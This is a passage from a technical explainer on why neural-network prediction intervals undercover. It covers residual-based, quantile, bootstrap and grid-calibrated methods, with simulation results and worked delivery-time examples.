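| 2: fat-tailed noise | 0.921 | 0.890 | 0.929 | 0.914 |
| 3: skewed noise | 0.923 | 0.902 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| 4: normal, varying | 0.944 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.921 |
| 5: fat-tailed, varying | 0.938 | 0.916 | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| 6: skewed, varying | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.945 |

Wider networks had lower coverage in every model. In Model 1, increasing the layer width from 10 to 50 neurons lowered coverage from 0.916 to 0.887 with 2,000 training cases and from 0.918 to 0.908 with 10,000. The narrower network has 181 weights and the wider one has 2,901, more than the 2,000 training cases. Wu and Politis suggest that still larger networks might do better, since prediction error sometimes falls after its peak as models grow, but they did not test any.

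They attribute the undercoverage to estimation variability and, where the noise is not normal, to assuming the wrong distribution. The wrong distribution can hardly matter at the 95% level, because with the correct mean and standard deviation, ± 1.96 standard deviations would cover 95.0% of the normal noise, 94.7% of the fat-tailed noise and 95.3% of the skewed noise. Nearly all of the shortfall must therefore come from errors in the two fitted networks.

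The intervals are longer than ideal on average. In Model 1 the ideal length is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92, and the average lengths ranged from 3.98 to 4.27. In Model 4 perfect estimates would give an average of 5.88 over all inputs, and the actual averages lay between 8.2 and 10.1. The undercoverage must therefore come from intervals that are in the wrong place, or too long at some inputs and too short at others. We can use the coverage formula to estimate roughly how large these errors are. In Model 1 with 2,000 cases and width 50, the extra length should add 1.3 points, but coverage is 6.3 points below nominal. Squared errors in the centre and half-width must then lower coverage by about 7.6 points, which means E[e²] + E[δ²] is about two thirds of the noise variance. The formula is less accurate for errors this large, and we can't separate the centre errors from the half-width errors using the published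 averages.

The formula's sensitivity to small errors in the mean probably accounts for much of the unevenness. Take an input in Model 1 with X₁ = 2 and a sine term of zero, so that the mean outcome is 4 and the mean square is 17. If κ̂ is exactly right but μ̂ is 4.1, the estimated variance is 0.19 instead of 1, and the half-width is 0.85 instead of 1.96. If μ̂ is 3.9, the half-width is 2.62. Intervals with one common width lack this sensitivity, so the losses in the table do not apply to every residual-based interval.

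Wu and Politis excluded test points with a negative variance estimate from their averages. The estimates had failed badly at these points, and a user would have received no usable interval for them. If one point in 50 were like this and counted as a miss, coverage of 0.916 would fall to 0.898.

Increasing the data from 2,000 to 10,000 cases improved coverage less than the 1/n rule predicts. In Model 1 at width 10, coverage was 3.4 points below the 95% target with 2,000 cases. Under the rule, the shortfall should shrink to 0.7 points with 10,000 cases, giving coverage of 94.3%, but measured coverage was 91.8%. Small networks may be unable to fit the mean closely enough, or the fixed training schedule may have left errors that more data did not remove. The simulation does not show which explanation is correct.

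Model 6 is the exception, with coverage at or above 95% in seven of the ten combinations of sample size and width, and 94.5% in the other three. But the average length of its intervals was between 9.8 and 12.9, compared with 5.88 for an interval of ± 1.96 true standard deviations.

### Why practitioners leave the error out

The omission predates the current interest in neural networks. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, wrote that forecasters most often compute intervals from a theoretical formula that takes the best-fitting model as given, and warned that the results tend to be too narrow. *Five different sources of error* (2016) lists random noise, estimated parameters, choices such as the number of past values in the model, doubt about whether the model was ever right, and doubt about whether it will stay right. Standard time-series intervals typically include only the noise,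 and omitting the other sources can lower coverage substantially. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* cites a 2002 study in which nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a family of methods that weight recent observations most, covered as little as 71% to 87% of held-out data.

Setting the estimation error to zero from the start is often reasonable for simple methods, but the justification does not carry over from a model with three parameters to a network with 3,000. According to the forecasting textbook section *Prediction intervals*, the standard deviation of a one-step-ahead forecast is almost the same as that of the residuals, and exactly the same for a method with no parameters to estimate. Parrella and Wu call the omission "tempting", and asymptotic validity makes it look harmless.

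The more practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Linear regression software calculates the variance of the estimation error from the same matrix it uses for the fit. Training a neural network ordinarily produces one set of weights and doesn't show how much they would differ with another sample or another run. To find out, the firm has to retrain the network many times, as it does for leave-one-out residuals, and start over whenever it updates the network. Parrella and Wu give this as a reason to look for a correction that takes less computation. Their correction uses a network trained once on the whole series, although they acknowledge that refitting it for each past forecast would be stricter.

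Wu knows of no result that gives the limiting distribution of a deep network's estimation error for time-series data, and has to assume that one exists. In the applied work Wu reviews, such as network forecasts of flour prices, traffic and solar energy, researchers usually either report no measure of accuracy or build intervals that ignore estimation variability.

### What the usual estimates miss

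Researchers who allow for estimation error often capture only part of it. Many use a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Jiménez and colleagues show that, however many networks the ensemble contains, the variance of its predictions measures only the variation between training runs. Because the networks share one data set, it excludes the variation that would come from drawing a different one. Jiménez and colleagues also show, with their oscillating test curve, that it excludes bias.

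A simulation of 20 data sets, with ten networks trained on each, provided a reference variance for comparing eight methods. With 100 training cases, the reference variance averaged 0.041 over the test inputs. A deep ensemble estimated 0.007, and dropout, which switches off random neurons in a single network to produce varying predictions, estimated 0.009. Networks trained on random resamples of the data estimated 0.006, although resampling should capture some of the variance that comes from the choice of training sample. With 500 cases, the reference fell to 0.013, and the estimates from these three methods ranged from 0.003 to 0.008.

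The exact ratios are uncertain, because each estimate averages only five runs, and for the ensemble and the resampled networks the variation between runs was as large as the estimate. Jiménez and colleagues' table also shows three Bayesian methods above the reference with 100 cases, two of them by factors of about 50 and 100, although the paper describes underestimation across all the methods. They interpret those high values as a failure to learn the function.

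Including a sixth of the estimation error's variance in an interval raises coverage only slightly. Suppose the courier's noise variance is 16 and estimation error adds 9, all from differences between samples and training runs. An interval that includes a sixth of the 9 covers 90% of deliveries, compared with 88% for one that includes none. Bias would lower coverage further. In the simulation with 100 cases, the ensemble's average bias was 0.147, so its mean squared bias was at least 0.022, which is three times the ensemble's variance estimate.

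A firm with enough records can directly estimate the part of the estimation error that comes from the sample. Jiménez and colleagues divided about 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. Differences between subsets show the effect of the sample, and differences within a subset show the effect of the training run. The resulting variance applies to networks trained on about 12,000 trips, so it will usually overstate the variance of a network trained on all 1.2 million. It doesn't measure bias, which Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing separately, for example on held-out data.

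## Intervals the network is trained to output

A residual-based interval gets its width after training, from the network's errors. Changing the training loss can instead make the network output an interval directly. One training run then gives an interval for every input, and the width can vary between inputs, for example wider for a mountain village than for a city flat. The output can be a mean and a variance, a pair of quantiles, or just two limits.

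### A mean and a variance

A mean–variance network has two outputs, μ̂(x) and v̂(x). *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) credits the design to Nix and Weigend, who published it in 1994. The analyst trains both outputs together by minimising the average, over the training cases, of

(y − μ̂(x))²/(2v̂(x)) + ½ log v̂(x).

This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with that mean and variance, up to a constant. The 95% interval is μ̂(x) ± 1.96·√v̂(x).

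*Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) explains that a larger variance reduces the penalty for errors but increases the logarithm term in the loss. Suppose the network predicts 47 minutes and the parcel takes 55, a squared error of 64. The loss is 3.39 if the variance output is 16, 2.58 if it is 64 and 2.90 if it is 256. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error or, for a group of similar inputs, their mean squared residual.

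These are training residuals, so the design has the same main weakness as the residual-based interval. In the linear regression with 100 cases and 20 coefficients, minimising this loss with one constant variance gives the least-squares fit and a variance of about 0.80. The interval is therefore the same as before, with 88% coverage. A flexible network can do much worse. Where μ̂ passes exactly through a training outcome, the error term is zero and the logarithm falls without limit as v̂ approaches zero. Early stopping, a penalty on the weights or a minimum variance can prevent this.

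An older variant estimates the variance from separate data. Su, Ting and Ansel (2018), in *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, trained one network on half the data to predict the outcome and another on the other half to predict the first network's squared errors. Because the second network learns from held-out errors, its variance estimates include estimation error, but splitting the data leaves each network with less to train on.

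Assuming a normal distribution can also make the intervals too wide, because a few extreme outcomes inflate the fitted variance and so widen the intervals for ordinary cases. Pourkamali-Anaraki adds an output for the degrees of freedom of a Student's t distribution, which lets the network fit fat tails without a large variance. In that paper's tests, the intervals were narrower than those of Gaussian networks and still had adequate coverage.

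### Two quantiles

A normal distribution is symmetric, which suits parcels badly if they are very late more often than very early. Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced for linear models in 1978, assumes no shape for the noise. The τ-quantile at x is the value that the outcome stays below with probability τ. For a 95% interval, a quantile network outputs estimates of the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles. The loss for an estimate q is the pinball loss:

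τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

With τ = 0.8, each minute an outcome is above q adds 0.8 to the loss, and each minute it is below q adds 0.2. Suppose ten deliveries on one route took 38, 41, 43, 44, 46, 47, 49, 52, 58 and 72 minutes.

| Estimate q | Cost of outcomes above q | Cost of outcomes below q | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 28.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 |
| 52 | 20.8 | 11.2 | 32.0 |
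| 58 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| 72 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

When q is between 49 and 52 minutes, raising it by a minute adds 0.2 to the loss for each of the seven deliveries below q and subtracts 0.8 for each of the three above, so the loss falls by 1.0. Between 52 and 58, eight deliveries are below q and two are above, so raising q adds 1.6 and subtracts 1.6, and the loss stays flat. Above 58, the loss rises. The minimum is therefore where 80% of the outcomes lie below q. It would be in the same place if the slowest delivery had taken 172 minutes instead of 72.

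The flat stretch also shows that ten deliveries are too few to estimate a quantile precisely. Limits of 52 and 58 minutes fit them equally well but would cover different shares of new deliveries.

Estimated quantiles also vary between training runs. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) tests networks that approximate calculations for particle collisions. As the nominal level approaches zero, the lower and upper limits should meet at the median and coverage should fall to zero. Measured coverage instead levelled off at about 10%, because training the median twice gave two slightly different curves with outcomes between them. Coverage was close to nominal at levels above 30%.

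### Narrow limits with a coverage target

Quantile limits leave a fixed share of outcomes outside at each end. Lower–upper bound estimation, which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2011, constrains only the total. Let W be the average width of the intervals relative to the range of the outcomes, C the share of training outcomes inside them and c the target. The loss is

W if C ≥ c, and W·(1 + e^(−η(C − c))) if C < c,

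where η is a large constant, such as 50. With a 90% target, a drop in coverage from 90% to 88% multiplies the loss by 3.7. But W also multiplies the penalty, so intervals of zero width have a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Moreover, C changes in jumps as a limit passes an outcome, which makes the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient training.

Su and colleagues avoid both problems by rescaling the intervals during training. For each case in a batch, they calculate the factor by which its interval [l, u] must stretch around its centre to just reach the outcome:

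kᵢ = |u + l − 2yᵢ| / |u − l|.

Each interval in a training batch is given a factor, the amount by which it must be stretched about its midpoint to just reach the true value. If the interval runs from 40 to 54 minutes and the parcel takes 61, the factor is 2. For a 90% target, k is the 90th percentile of these factors, and training minimises k times the total width of the batch's intervals. Shrinking every interval by the same proportion doesn't reduce this loss, because k grows to match. In practice, k is an average of the factors close to that percentile, since otherwise its gradient would depend on only one case in each batch. After training, it is recommended to rescale all intervals once more on held-out data.

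Su and colleagues tested this on about 634,000 sales of internet domain names and 515,000 songs, for which the networks predicted the year of release. They first rescaled every method's intervals to cover exactly 90%, which makes the comparison of widths fair but means the results don't show how much each method would have undercovered on its own. Their intervals for domain prices averaged $2,756 wide, compared with $3,437 for an ensemble method and $3,485 for quantile regression. For songs, the advantage over quantile regression was small, 21.3 years against 22.5.

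The objective also conflicts with conditional coverage. Su and colleagues consider it an advantage that their intervals can leave out different shares of outcomes for different inputs. For the courier's city and mountain deliveries, with standard deviations of 4 and 14 minutes, intervals of ± 7.7 minutes in the city and ± 15.1 in the mountains give the smallest average width with 90% total coverage. Coverage is then 94% in the city and 72% in the mountains. The average width is 18.3 minutes, compared with 19.7 if both groups have 90% coverage. More data or better training would not raise coverage in the mountains, because these intervals minimize the loss. The pinball loss, by contrast, has its minimum at the correct quantile for each input.

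### How much coverage quantile regression loses

With unlimited data and perfect training, minimizing these losses recovers features of the outcome's distribution at x, so the resulting intervals describe the noise. None of the losses includes a term for how much the fitted limits would change with a different training sample or random seed, and the user treats the limits as exact. Random errors in the limits lower coverage through the same second-order effect as errors in a predicted mean.

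Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the loss of coverage for linear quantile regression. They assume that Y is a linear function of d independent, standard normal inputs plus noise. The noise is independent of the inputs and has a smooth density, but its shape can otherwise be almost anything. The analyst fits a linear upper limit with an intercept by minimising the pinball loss at a level α above ½, without any penalty on the coefficients. The true quantile is itself linear, so the model is correct. As n and d grow together, with d/n fixed at a small value, the share of new outcomes below the fitted limit converges to approximately

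α − (α − ½)·d/n.

For α = 0.9 and ten cases per input, coverage is 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86. The result concerns training-conditional coverage. In large problems, the intervals fitted to nearly every training sample undercover by this amount.

The theorem covers a single upper limit, and Bai and colleagues expect similar results for two-sided intervals. Applying the formula at both ends gives a coverage of c(1 − d/n) for a nominal level c. With 20 cases per input, a 90% interval covers about 85.5%. With normal noise, an interval built from least-squares residuals covers about 88% in the same setting. Quantile regression assumes nothing about the noise's shape, so it has to estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles from the few training outcomes near them. Its slopes therefore have about 4.5 times the variance of least-squares slopes, and its intervals undercover more.

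Errors in the fitted slopes make the limit too high for some inputs and too low for others, while an error in the intercept shifts it by the same amount everywhere. Bai and colleagues prove that slope errors always lower coverage in this setting, but the intercept error can lower or raise it, depending on the noise. For normal noise, their formulas imply that slope errors account for about 3.3 of the 4 points of coverage lost in the example, and the intercept error accounts for the other 0.7. With some other noise distributions, slope errors lower coverage by more than 4 points, but the fitted intercept is too high, which raises coverage enough to bring the total loss back to 4.

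Slope errors can lower coverage even when the noise variance is not constant. Bai and colleagues prove that any small slope error lowers coverage by at least a constant times the square of the error's size. They assume that the true quantile is linear, the intercept is known, the inputs and noise are symmetric, the noise distribution has a single peak and the quantile level is above ¾.

Coverage of an upper limit falls to about 0.5 when the input variables sufficiently outnumber the training cases. If the noise is symmetric and has light tails, gradient descent on the pinball loss then ends at a function that passes through every training outcome. New outcomes fall above this function about as often as below it, whatever the value of α. Training a lower limit in the same way produces the same function, so a two-sided interval would have zero width, like the residual-based interval of a model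 that fits its training data exactly.

### Coverage measured on networks

Bai and colleagues also trained quantile networks on 80% of each of six public data sets, repeating every experiment with eight random seeds. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 512 neurons and no regularisation. In one variant, they trained only the output layer of the wider network and left its hidden layers at their random starting weights. The table shows the percentage of test outcomes below a nominal 90% upper limit.

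| Data set | Training cases | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community (crime rates) | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bike (rentals) | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Star (school results) | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| MEPS 19 (medical survey) | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| MEPS 20 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
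| MEPS 21 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The wider network had lower coverage on every data set. The linear model stayed near 90%. Its largest shortfall was on Community, where coverage was 88.6% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. This is compatible with the theorem, since the formula gives 87.5% for 100 inputs and 1,599 cases.

The formula is not accurate for networks if d is taken to be the number of weights. On Community, the output layer alone has about 512 trainable weights. The formula would give 77% coverage for that many, but actual coverage was 87.9%. On Bike, the wide network has about 31 weights per training case and loses only 2.3 points of coverage. The theorem explains why flexible quantile models undercover, but it can't be used to predict how much a given network will undercover.

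Later measurements range from clear undercoverage to almost none. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the 80% intervals of a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a time-series forecasting network, covered only 71% of outcomes. Ensembles of decision trees did little better, at 73–74%, so undercoverage is not limited to networks. The predicted quantiles of models pretrained on large collections of other time series were within 0.02 of their nominal levels. In *$t_0$* (2026), another pretrained network's 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% intervals covered 47.8%, over 97 forecasting tasks. Pretrained models have probably seen enough data to make estimation error small, although they also differ from the Temporal Fusion Transformer in other ways.

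Language models can also state numerical intervals without training on these losses. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search a fixed archive of news articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Newer models generally did better, so models released since then may do better than these figures. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found far lower coverage, between 9% and 44%, for nominal 95% intervals on 400 population statistics. Those are fixed quantities rather than future outcomes, and the models had no search tool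 in the main experiment.

### Adjusting the fitted quantiles

If the shortfall is predictable, the analyst can aim higher. Solving the formula of Bai and colleagues for the level that gives a coverage of τ yields

τ′ = (τ − ½·d/n)/(1 − d/n),

which is 0.944 for τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1. This relies on their linear model and on a small d/n. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, choose the level from the data instead. They estimate coverage as the share of training outcomes that would fall below a limit fitted without them, and then pick the level at which this leave-one-out coverage equals the target.

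Leave-one-out estimates normally require n refits, but for linear quantile regression Gibbs and colleagues obtain all n from a single fit. The fit also gives each training case a dual variable between −(1 − τ) and τ. They prove that, under mild conditions, this variable is negative if the case's outcome would lie below the limit fitted without that case and positive if it would lie above.

A rough count for 1,000 cases, 100 inputs and τ = 0.9 shows why coverage is four percentage points too low. The fitted limit passes exactly through about 100 training outcomes, with about 850 below it and 50 above. When d/n is small, the dual variables for those 100 outcomes are spread roughly evenly between −0.1 and 0.9, so about 90 are positive. The outcomes with positive dual variables lie on the limit only because they were used to fit it, and each would lie above the limit if it were left out. Leave-one-out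 coverage is therefore (850 + 10)/1,000 = 0.86, as in the theorem.

In simulations with normal data and a 90% target, adjusting the level alone restored coverage when d/n was at most 0.1. With more inputs per training case, coverage stayed below 90% even at levels close to 1. At such a level, the fitted limit has no training outcomes above it and touches about d of them. Nearly all of those d outcomes would lie above the limit if the analyst refitted it without them, so coverage can't rise much above 1 − d/n.

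Gibbs and colleagues' additive adjustment keeps the level at τ and replaces the fitted intercept with a constant c. They refit the slopes for each candidate c and choose the c whose leave-one-out coverage is closest to the target. Conformalized quantile regression also adds a constant, but it leaves the slopes unchanged and calculates the constant from held-out cases. In the simulations, the additive adjustment alone failed once d/n reached about 0.3. Increasing c further did not help, because the refitted slopes grow with it.

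A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared slopes to the loss, removes both limits. Gibbs and colleagues tune it together with the level or the constant. Several combinations usually reach the target, and they choose the one whose misses are least correlated with any input. A large enough penalty alone can restore coverage, but in their simulations it made the slopes less accurate than tuning the penalty and the level together.

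The tests used 400 training cases from the crime data and 200 from data on how often people shared news articles, with 20 random splits of each. Ordinary quantile regression undercovered more as inputs were added, while the adjusted methods kept coverage near 90%. The level and additive adjustments gave the narrowest intervals of the methods with correct coverage, but their misses were more strongly related to the inputs than those of a third method, which refits the model for every new case and needs no penalty.

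The computational shortcut depends on the fitting problem being convex, so that an optimiser can find its overall minimum, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. An analyst can still raise the level of a quantile network or add a constant to its limits, but must tune either adjustment without the shortcut.

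## Bootstrap and grid-calibrated intervals

The bootstrap imitates drawing new data sets by sampling from the recorded deliveries as if they were the whole population. It then trains a new network on each sample. The spread of these networks' predictions at an input estimates how much the original prediction depends on the sample and on the training run.

### Resample, retrain, predict, repeat

The basic procedure for a network has four steps:

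1. Draw n cases at random from the n training cases, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train a new network on this sample with the same design and training schedule as the original.
3. Record its prediction at the new input x.
4. Repeat B times, where B is usually a few hundred or a thousand.

The probability that a given case is missing from a resample is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so each network is trained on only about 63% of the distinct cases. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021) note this drawback in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*. They add that the method in this simple form assumes independent cases from one distribution, which rules out most time series.

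If the firm uses early stopping and resamples the data before splitting it into training and validation parts, copies of the same delivery can end up in both, making the validation error too low. Ben Arie and Gorfine avoid this by splitting first and resampling only the training part.

Suppose the retrained networks' predictions at x have a standard deviation of 3 minutes around 47. Then 47 ± 5.9 minutes is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the mean delivery time, provided that the bias is small. It is too narrow to be a 95% prediction interval, because if the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, it contains only 76% of new delivery times. More data lowers this coverage further. Once the standard deviation of the predictions has fallen to 0.4 minutes, the interval is ± 0.8 minutes and contains 15% of new delivery times.

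To turn the spread into a prediction interval, the firm has to include noise, for example by adding a randomly drawn residual to each retrained network's prediction. The 95% interval then becomes ± 9.8 minutes. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues found in simulations that bootstrap prediction intervals had roughly the right coverage at the 95% and 99% levels, but did less well at 90% than the ensemble method they propose.

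### Randomness that counts twice

Retraining on a bootstrap sample also changes the starting weights and the batch order. If we assume for simplicity that the sample and the training run have uncorrelated effects on the prediction, with variances v₁ and v₂, then the prediction has variance v₁ + v₂. Ben Arie and Gorfine show that measuring the spread of the retrained networks around the original prediction gives v₁ + 2v₂ instead, because the original network is also one random run and its deviation enters every difference.

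One way to correct the bootstrap is to train M networks on the original data, in addition to the B bootstrap networks, and measure their spread around their average. In simulations of bands for patients' survival curves, B was 200 and M was 100, for a total of 300 training runs. The uncorrected bootstrap bands always had coverage above the nominal level, while the corrected bands came reasonably close to it.

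A survival curve is a fixed function, so the width of its band depends entirely on estimation error. A prediction interval also includes noise variance, so double counting widens it by a smaller percentage. With v₁ = 6, v₂ = 3 and a noise variance of 16, a confidence interval is 15% too wide, but a prediction interval is only 6% too wide and covers 96% instead of 95%.

### The pertinent prediction interval

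Dimitris Politis proposed a more systematic approach in a 2015 book, which approximates the distribution of the whole predictive root instead of estimating noise and estimation error separately. Wu and Politis note that the book gave no coverage guarantee. In the bootstrap world, the fitted network f̂ takes the place of the true function, and a retrained network f̂* takes the place of the fitted one. The bootstrap version of the root is

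Y* − f̂*(x) = ε* + [f̂(x) − f̂*(x)].

The analyst knows everything on the right-hand side and can generate as many bootstrap roots as computing time allows. The pertinent prediction interval is the original prediction plus the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of these roots. Wu gives an algorithm for time series. For regression with additive noise that has the same distribution at every input, it simplifies to the following:

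1. Train f̂ on the n cases, calculate the residuals and subtract their mean.
2. For each training input xᵢ, add a randomly drawn residual to f̂(xᵢ). The sum is an artificial outcome Yᵢ*.
3. Train a new network f̂* on the pairs (xᵢ, Yᵢ*), using the same settings.
4. Draw another residual ε* and record the root R* = f̂(x) + ε* − f̂*(x).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times and take the quantiles q*(α/2) and q*(1 − α/2) of the roots.
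6. Report the interval from f̂(x) + q*(α/2) to f̂(x) + q*(1 − α/2).

If f̂ predicts 47 minutes, a retrained network predicts 49, and the drawn residual is +5, the root is 47 + 5 − 49 = +3. If 1,000 roots have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, their 2.5% quantile has a standard error of about 0.4 minutes. Drawing residuals takes almost no computation, so the analyst can reduce this standard error by combining each retrained network with all the residuals.

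This version largely avoids the double counting because the artificial outcomes come from f̂ itself. The function that the new networks are trained to fit therefore includes the chance effects of f̂'s training run.

Wu's formal definition of a pertinent interval has three conditions. The bootstrap noise must converge to the true noise distribution. Noise and estimation error must be independent in the bootstrap world, as they are in reality. Finally, the estimation error, multiplied by a factor that grows as fast as the error shrinks (√n in linear regression), must have the same limiting distribution in both worlds. Asymptotic validity alone does not require an interval to get the distribution of this vanishing error right.

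### Small residuals and bias

The pertinent interval still undercovers because it uses training residuals, which are too small. In the linear regression with 100 cases and 20 coefficients, the residuals have a variance of 0.80 instead of 1. The variance of the bootstrap estimation error shrinks in proportion, to 0.80 × 0.253 = 0.20. The roots therefore have a variance of 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, while real prediction errors have a variance of 1.253. Coverage is 92%, compared with 88% for the residual-based interval.

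Multiplying the residuals by √(100/80) before resampling them raises coverage to about 95%. Using leave-one-out residuals instead raises it too far, to 97%, because they already contain estimation error and the retrained networks add it again. No such multiplier is available for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly. Its artificial outcomes lie almost exactly on f̂, so the retrained networks nearly reproduce f̂ and the interval shrinks to almost zero width.

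Bias is harder for the bootstrap to detect, and Calvo-Pardo and colleagues say that the literature usually neglects it. Suppose the true mean on Friday evenings is 60 minutes, but the network smooths out the peak and predicts 55. In the bootstrap world the true value is 55. If the retrained networks flatten the peak again, to 52, the roots are centred on +3 and the interval moves up by 3 minutes, which corrects part of the error. But if the network missed the peak because it cannot represent one, the retrained networks easily reproduce f̂, and the roots show no bias. The misfit still enlarges the residuals, which widens the interval somewhat, but at every input rather than only on Fridays.

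Ben Arie and Gorfine have to assume that bias is small compared with variance. In one of their simulated settings, coverage was very sensitive to the number of layers, and they suggest that networks may need more layers for the assumption to hold.

### Wu's extension to time series

Wu's paper of August 2026 generates whole new time series, because resampling single observations would destroy their order. The model is Yₜ = f(Yₜ₋₁, …, Yₜ₋d) + εₜ, where each value is a function of the previous d values plus independent noise. Wu fits f with a fully connected network that uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

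The algorithm starts each bootstrap series from a randomly chosen stretch of the data and simulates forward, adding a randomly drawn residual at every step. It discards the first part of each series (100 steps in the simulations) so that the starting point no longer matters, and trains a new network on the rest. It then resets the most recent values to the observed ones, because the forecast must start from them. Finally, it simulates the future with f̂, predicts it with f̂*, and records a root for each step ahead.

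Wu assumes that the true function is smooth, that the series is stationary, and that dependence between distant values fades exponentially. Under these and some more technical conditions, the paper proves several results:

- The network converges to the true function, and the residuals' distribution converges to that of the noise.
- The plain quantile interval, which simulates the future with residuals but never retrains, is asymptotically valid.
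- The bootstrap series keeps the fading dependence, and its long-run distribution converges to that of the original series.

Wu assumes that the network's magnified estimation error has a limiting distribution and argues that the bootstrap error must have the same limit, because the bootstrap series has the same long-run distribution and the network has the same design and settings. This doesn't necessarily follow. For the maximum of a sample from a uniform distribution, the ordinary bootstrap is known to fail even though the resampled distribution converges to the true one. Another condition requires the density of past values to stay above a positive constant over their whole domain, which is impossible for a series with normal noise, like those in the simulations. A local version of the condition is enough for convergence at a single point.

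The practical case for the pertinent interval therefore depends mostly on simulations. Wu used three models with normal noise, in which the next value depends on one, five or ten previous values, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for one-step-ahead predictions, with their average length in brackets.

| Previous values used | n | Plain quantile interval | Pertinent interval |
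|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.927 (4.11) | 0.941 (4.28) |
| 1 | 200 | 0.935 (3.84) | 0.932 (3.88) |
| 1 | 500 | 0.950 (3.88) | 0.953 (3.88) |
| 5 | 50 | 0.907 (4.42) | 0.920 (4.63) |
| 5 | 200 | 0.877 (4.05) | 0.895 (4.36) |
| 5 | 500 | 0.880 (3.75) | 0.910 (4.18) |
| 10 | 50 | 0.897 (4.34) | 0.918 (4.60) |
| 10 | 200 | 0.848 (3.95) | 0.866 (4.35) |
| 10 | 500 | 0.961 (4.63) | 0.955 (4.65) |

The pertinent interval gains at most three points of coverage and in two cases loses slightly. In five of the nine settings it still covers 92% or less. With five previous values and 500 observations, the mean squared forecast error was 1.494, but the pertinent interval's length corresponds to a variance of only about 1.14. The plain interval's length corresponds to 0.91, less than the noise variance of 1, so overfitted residuals explain part of the shortfall. The retrained networks also seem to have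 captured less than half of the estimation error. These networks had learned very little, since a constant forecast would have a mean squared error of about 1.5.

The last row is misleading evidence that more data solves the problem. To save computing time, Wu trained those networks for fewer passes and with larger batches, making about 500 weight updates instead of 5,000. The shorter training probably left larger residuals, and the plain interval already covered 96%.

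Wu ran the same experiments with kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of similar past cases. With ten previous values and 50 observations, the plain kernel interval had an average length of 0.08 and coverage of 2%. Retraining raised coverage to only 15%, because the kernel fit had left almost no residuals to draw from.

On real data, the gains and the shortfalls were both larger. Wu took seven yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition, trained on moving windows of 50 or 100 years, and averaged coverage over one to five steps ahead. With 100 years and ten previous values, the pertinent interval covered 62% and the plain one 51%. With one previous value, they covered 89.1% and 88.9%. Wu does not explain why using 100 years instead of 50 lowered coverage for both methods, but the series may have changed over time.

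### Calibration on a grid

Wu and Politis tried to compensate for estimation error without a bootstrap. To build their calibrated interval, they place g equally spaced grid points q₁, …, q_g across the range of the training outcomes. For each grid point, they train a separate network on a target that is 1 if Y ≤ qⱼ and 0 otherwise. Each network estimates the mean of its target at x, which is the probability that the outcome is at or below that grid point.

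The true probabilities can't fall as q rises, but estimates from separately trained networks sometimes do. One correction goes through the estimates in order of increasing q and replaces each with the highest so far, while another goes in decreasing order and replaces each with the lowest so far. Wu and Politis recommend averaging the two results.

| Grid point (minutes) | Raw estimate | Left to right | Right to left | Average |
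|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 45 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 65 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a 95% interval, the lower endpoint is the largest grid point whose averaged estimate is at most 0.025, and the upper endpoint is the smallest grid point whose averaged estimate is at least 0.975. In this invented example, the interval runs from 45 to 65 minutes. The adjusted version moves each endpoint one grid step outward, to 40 and 70. The method doesn't assume additive noise, so intervals can be lopsided or wider in the mountains.

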